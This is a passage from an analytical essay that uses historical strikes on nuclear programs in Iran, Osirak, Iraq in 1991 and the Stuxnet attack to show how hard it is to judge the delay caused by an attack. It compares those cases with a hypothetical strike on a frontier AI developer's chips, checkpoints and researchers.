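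The IAEA normally checks highly enriched uranium every month. By June 2026, it could not say how much Iran had, where the uranium was or whether Iran had stopped enriching. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, estimated that 265 to 287 kilograms were at Isfahan, perhaps 80 at Fordo and the rest at Natanz, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). A bomb needs about 42 kilograms of this material, so the Fordo share alone would be nearly enough for two.

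The inspectors also could not account for an enrichment plant that Iran had declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. Diplomats believe the plant is in tunnels at Isfahan. According to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA told its members in November 2026 that it did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material.

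The US claims to know much more. On 6 December 2026, PBS News' *CIA chief says Russia won't end Ukraine war this winter* (2026) reported Ratcliffe saying that US intelligence knows exactly what Iran is doing with its nuclear program. i24NEWS's *CIA chief* (2026) adds that he claimed to know exactly where the enriched uranium is. He could be right, since the CIA has spies and intercepted messages that the IAEA lacks. But nobody outside the government can check his claims, and he could not predict from the uranium's current location when Iran will use it.

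It is still unclear which of the 2025 estimates was most accurate. Iran has apparently not resumed enrichment, but this is weak evidence against the DIA's estimate that it could restart within months, because Gabbard's testimony suggests that Iran did not try. It may have feared that any new plant would be bombed. The attacks of 2026 then made it impossible to know how fast Iran would have recovered from those of 2025 alone.

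An estimate for an AI developer might be easier to check. A company that loses a training run has a strong commercial reason to resume it at once, so a long pause would be better evidence that it couldn't. But a developer that expected another strike might wait, as Iran may have done.

### Osirak, 1981

Older cases are useful because historians and inspectors later learned a good deal about what the target state was doing. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. The physical damage was never in much doubt, and France did not rebuild the reactor, but people still disagree about whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb.

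Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who used Iraqi sources, argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack had mixed effects. It forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route, enriching uranium instead of making plutonium in a reactor. But it also led Saddam Hussein's government to start a secret weapons program. The program was very inefficient, but Braut-Hegghammer concludes that it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later.

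Others think the strike usefully delayed Iraq's nuclear program, and that Iraq might otherwise have entered the 1991 Gulf War with a working reactor and perhaps plutonium. Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary during that war, later thanked David Ivri, the former commander of the Israeli air force, and wrote that the attack had made the American job much easier.

The two sides disagree mainly about what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor. If Iraq would have used it for weapons work within a few years, the strike caused a long delay. If Iraq would have continued without a dedicated weapons program, as Braut-Hegghammer's account suggests, the strike may have brought an Iraqi bomb closer. An analyst in July 1981 who knew the exact condition of every part of the reactor could still have been unable to tell which was more likely.

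### Iraq, 1991

The 1991 air campaign against Iraq shows what can go wrong when the attacker doesn't know what a nuclear program consists of. About a week after the bombing began that January, President George H. W. Bush said that precise attacks had put Saddam Hussein out of the business of building nuclear bombs for a long time.

The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), a study commissioned by the US Air Force, reached a very different conclusion. American planners started the war with two nuclear sites on their target list, but UN inspectors eventually found more than twenty, including sixteen main facilities. Western intelligence had largely missed Iraq's effort to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, a method the US had used in the 1940s and then abandoned.

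The planners could have assessed the damage at both listed sites perfectly and still been badly wrong about the program. If the twenty sites had been equally important, the original list would have covered only a tenth of the program. The coalition added other targets during the war, but its estimate of what remained undamaged could not include sites it did not know about.

Bush's prediction nevertheless came true. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons program in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it. Much of the credit belongs to the inspectors, who found the hidden equipment and supervised its destruction, and to the sanctions that followed. Judging wartime estimates only by whether Iraq later got a bomb would credit the bombing with what the inspections and sanctions achieved.

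### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet worm attacked the centrifuges at Natanz by changing their speed. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used IAEA inspection reports to work out how many it broke. They found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 installed machines in late 2009 or early 2010, which matches MIRI's figure of 11 percent. They concluded that the attackers had failed if they wanted to destroy every centrifuge quickly, but might have delayed the plant at least temporarily.

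In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka assesses Stuxnet's effect by looking at the Iranian program's progress instead of its losses. She argues that the evidence for a large setback is circumstantial and that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew while the worm was supposedly at work. Capacity could have grown even if Stuxnet broke 1,000 centrifuges, because many of the installed machines were not enriching uranium and Iran could improve the performance of the rest.

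The worm may have had an effect even though output rose, since output might have risen faster without it. But the rise does show that it is risky to estimate a delay in months directly from the number of broken machines. An analyst who learned that a strike had destroyed 11 percent of a developer's chips would face the same problem, because the developer might have idle chips in reserve or get more work out of the remaining ones.

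IAEA inspectors were monitoring Natanz during the Stuxnet attack, unlike Iran's enrichment sites after the 2025 strikes. Albright and Barzashka could therefore both use regular IAEA figures for the number of centrifuges and the amount of enriched uranium they produced. They still disagreed about how much the attack mattered, mainly because nobody knew how quickly Natanz would have expanded without it.

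### Do attacks usually cause delays?

*Attacking the Atom* (2011), by Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann, looks for a general pattern in past attacks on nuclear facilities. It finds that attacks have sometimes delayed a nuclear program, depending on the circumstances. This finding doesn't give analysts an average delay to apply to the next case.

There are too few cases for a reliable average, and each estimate depends, as with Osirak, on a date that can't be observed. The cases also may not be representative, because states choose their targets. If states mostly attack programs that depend on one vulnerable site, past strikes will have caused longer delays than a strike on a dispersed program would. If they mostly attack programs that already worry them, the targets will tend to be well funded and run by determined governments, and may recover faster than average.

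### Uranium and checkpoints

Iran's enriched uranium and an AI developer's checkpoints both store work that would take a long time to repeat, so the estimated delay depends heavily on whether they survive. CSIS estimates one to three months for Iran with its uranium and at least 6 to 12 months without it. In the earlier example of a training run 60 days old, moving to an equal cluster meant repeating one day of work with a recent checkpoint and 60 days with no checkpoint.

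The largest difference between enriched uranium and an AI model is that the model can be copied. Iran can move a kilogram of uranium, but it has to enrich more to get a second one. The uranium gas is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, and satellites photographed trucks at Fordo three days before the US strikes, which gave analysts some evidence to debate. A developer can send a checkpoint to another city overnight at almost no cost and still have the original.

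An attacker could in principle account for all of Iran's uranium, because the IAEA had measured the stock before the war. If inspectors found 440.9 kilograms in the tunnels, they would know that none was missing. Finding a model checkpoint in a wrecked data center, however, would not show how many other copies exist. For the same reason, Ratcliffe's claim to know exactly where the uranium is would make little sense if made about a checkpoint.

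Losing part of a uranium stock is less damaging than losing part of a checkpoint. Iran needs less than a tenth of its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent for one bomb, so an attacker that destroyed or buried 90 percent of it might not have delayed the first bomb at all. A random tenth of a checkpoint is useless, so a single damaged backup is a more serious problem than a few damaged cylinders of uranium. This difference matters less if the developer has another complete copy, because it can restore the whole checkpoint from that.

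### Centrifuges and chips

Centrifuges and AI chips are both delicate and needed in large numbers, and a picture of the building that houses them doesn't show how many still work. Nobody outside Iran knew how many centrifuges it had stored elsewhere, because it had kept the IAEA from monitoring its centrifuge production since early 2021. Outsiders also know little about most AI developers' spare chips.

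Iran would need a much smaller share of its machines to recover than an AI developer would. A few hundred advanced centrifuges, or 1 to 2 percent of a fleet of 20,000, could be enough because Iran's uranium needed little further enrichment and one bomb is a modest goal for a fleet that size. If a developer had 40 days of training left with all its chips running, finishing with 2 percent of them would take about 2,000 days, or five and a half years. Because the developer could not finish a frontier model in a small hidden workshop, hardware losses are more serious for AI than for a nearly completed nuclear program.

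But AI chips are much easier to replace than centrifuges. CSIS's second case assumes that Iran can build only 75 to 100 centrifuges a month. Export controls and sanctions block Iran from buying them openly, and no country rents them out. AI chips are mass-produced and sold commercially, and millions are already running in other companies' data centers. A developer in a friendly country can buy or rent them, and its government can take them from other users. A developer under strict export controls is in a position more like Iran's.

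The difference in markets also changes what an attack can accomplish. Destroying a centrifuge factory may remove a country's only source of centrifuges, but an attack on one developer's chips leaves the chip factories untouched, and a supplier in a third country can keep delivering replacements.

### Scientists and algorithms

Israel also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists. David Albright told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed," and that the killings had made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. The Pentagon apparently did not think the loss was decisive. According to TPS-IL, an Israeli news agency, a Pentagon report calls the program destroyed but says Iran still has the technical knowledge and experienced staff to attempt rebuilding.

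AI methods seem even harder to destroy, since many researchers have worked for more than one company and competitors publish some of the same ideas. Surviving AI models can also write code and do some of the research needed to rebuild, which surviving centrifuges cannot.

A country with a nuclear program is trying to repeat what other countries achieved decades ago, whereas a frontier AI developer needs methods that may not exist yet. Losing experienced people could therefore slow AI progress in ways that are hard to see, because nobody can list the discoveries they would have made. Estimates of the delay to a bomb can at least start from a known sequence of steps and a known quantity of uranium.

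### Inspectors and products

Inspectors had monitored Iran's program for years before the bombing, though their access was shrinking. Analysts knew the size of the uranium stock and the location of the main plants. The strikes may have delayed the program, but they also left analysts with much less of this information, which made any delay harder to measure.

Analysts assessing a bombed AI project would lack such a baseline, because no international agency inspects AI developers' clusters or counts their checkpoints. The American University article mentions sensors that can pick up radiation and other emissions from hidden nuclear facilities, but training a model gives off no signal as distinctive as radiation.

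On the other hand, AI companies sell their models, and a developer normally releases a new one every few months that anyone can test. Iran has no reason to show anyone a finished weapon, and it could stay just short of one for years without outsiders being sure. Competitors' models also give a rough idea of what the developer might have achieved without the strike, and analysts have no similar comparison for Iran. This evidence can be misleading, and it would disappear if a government took over the project and kept its models secret. AI analysts would then have no products to test, and they would also lack the years of inspection records that nuclear analysts started with.
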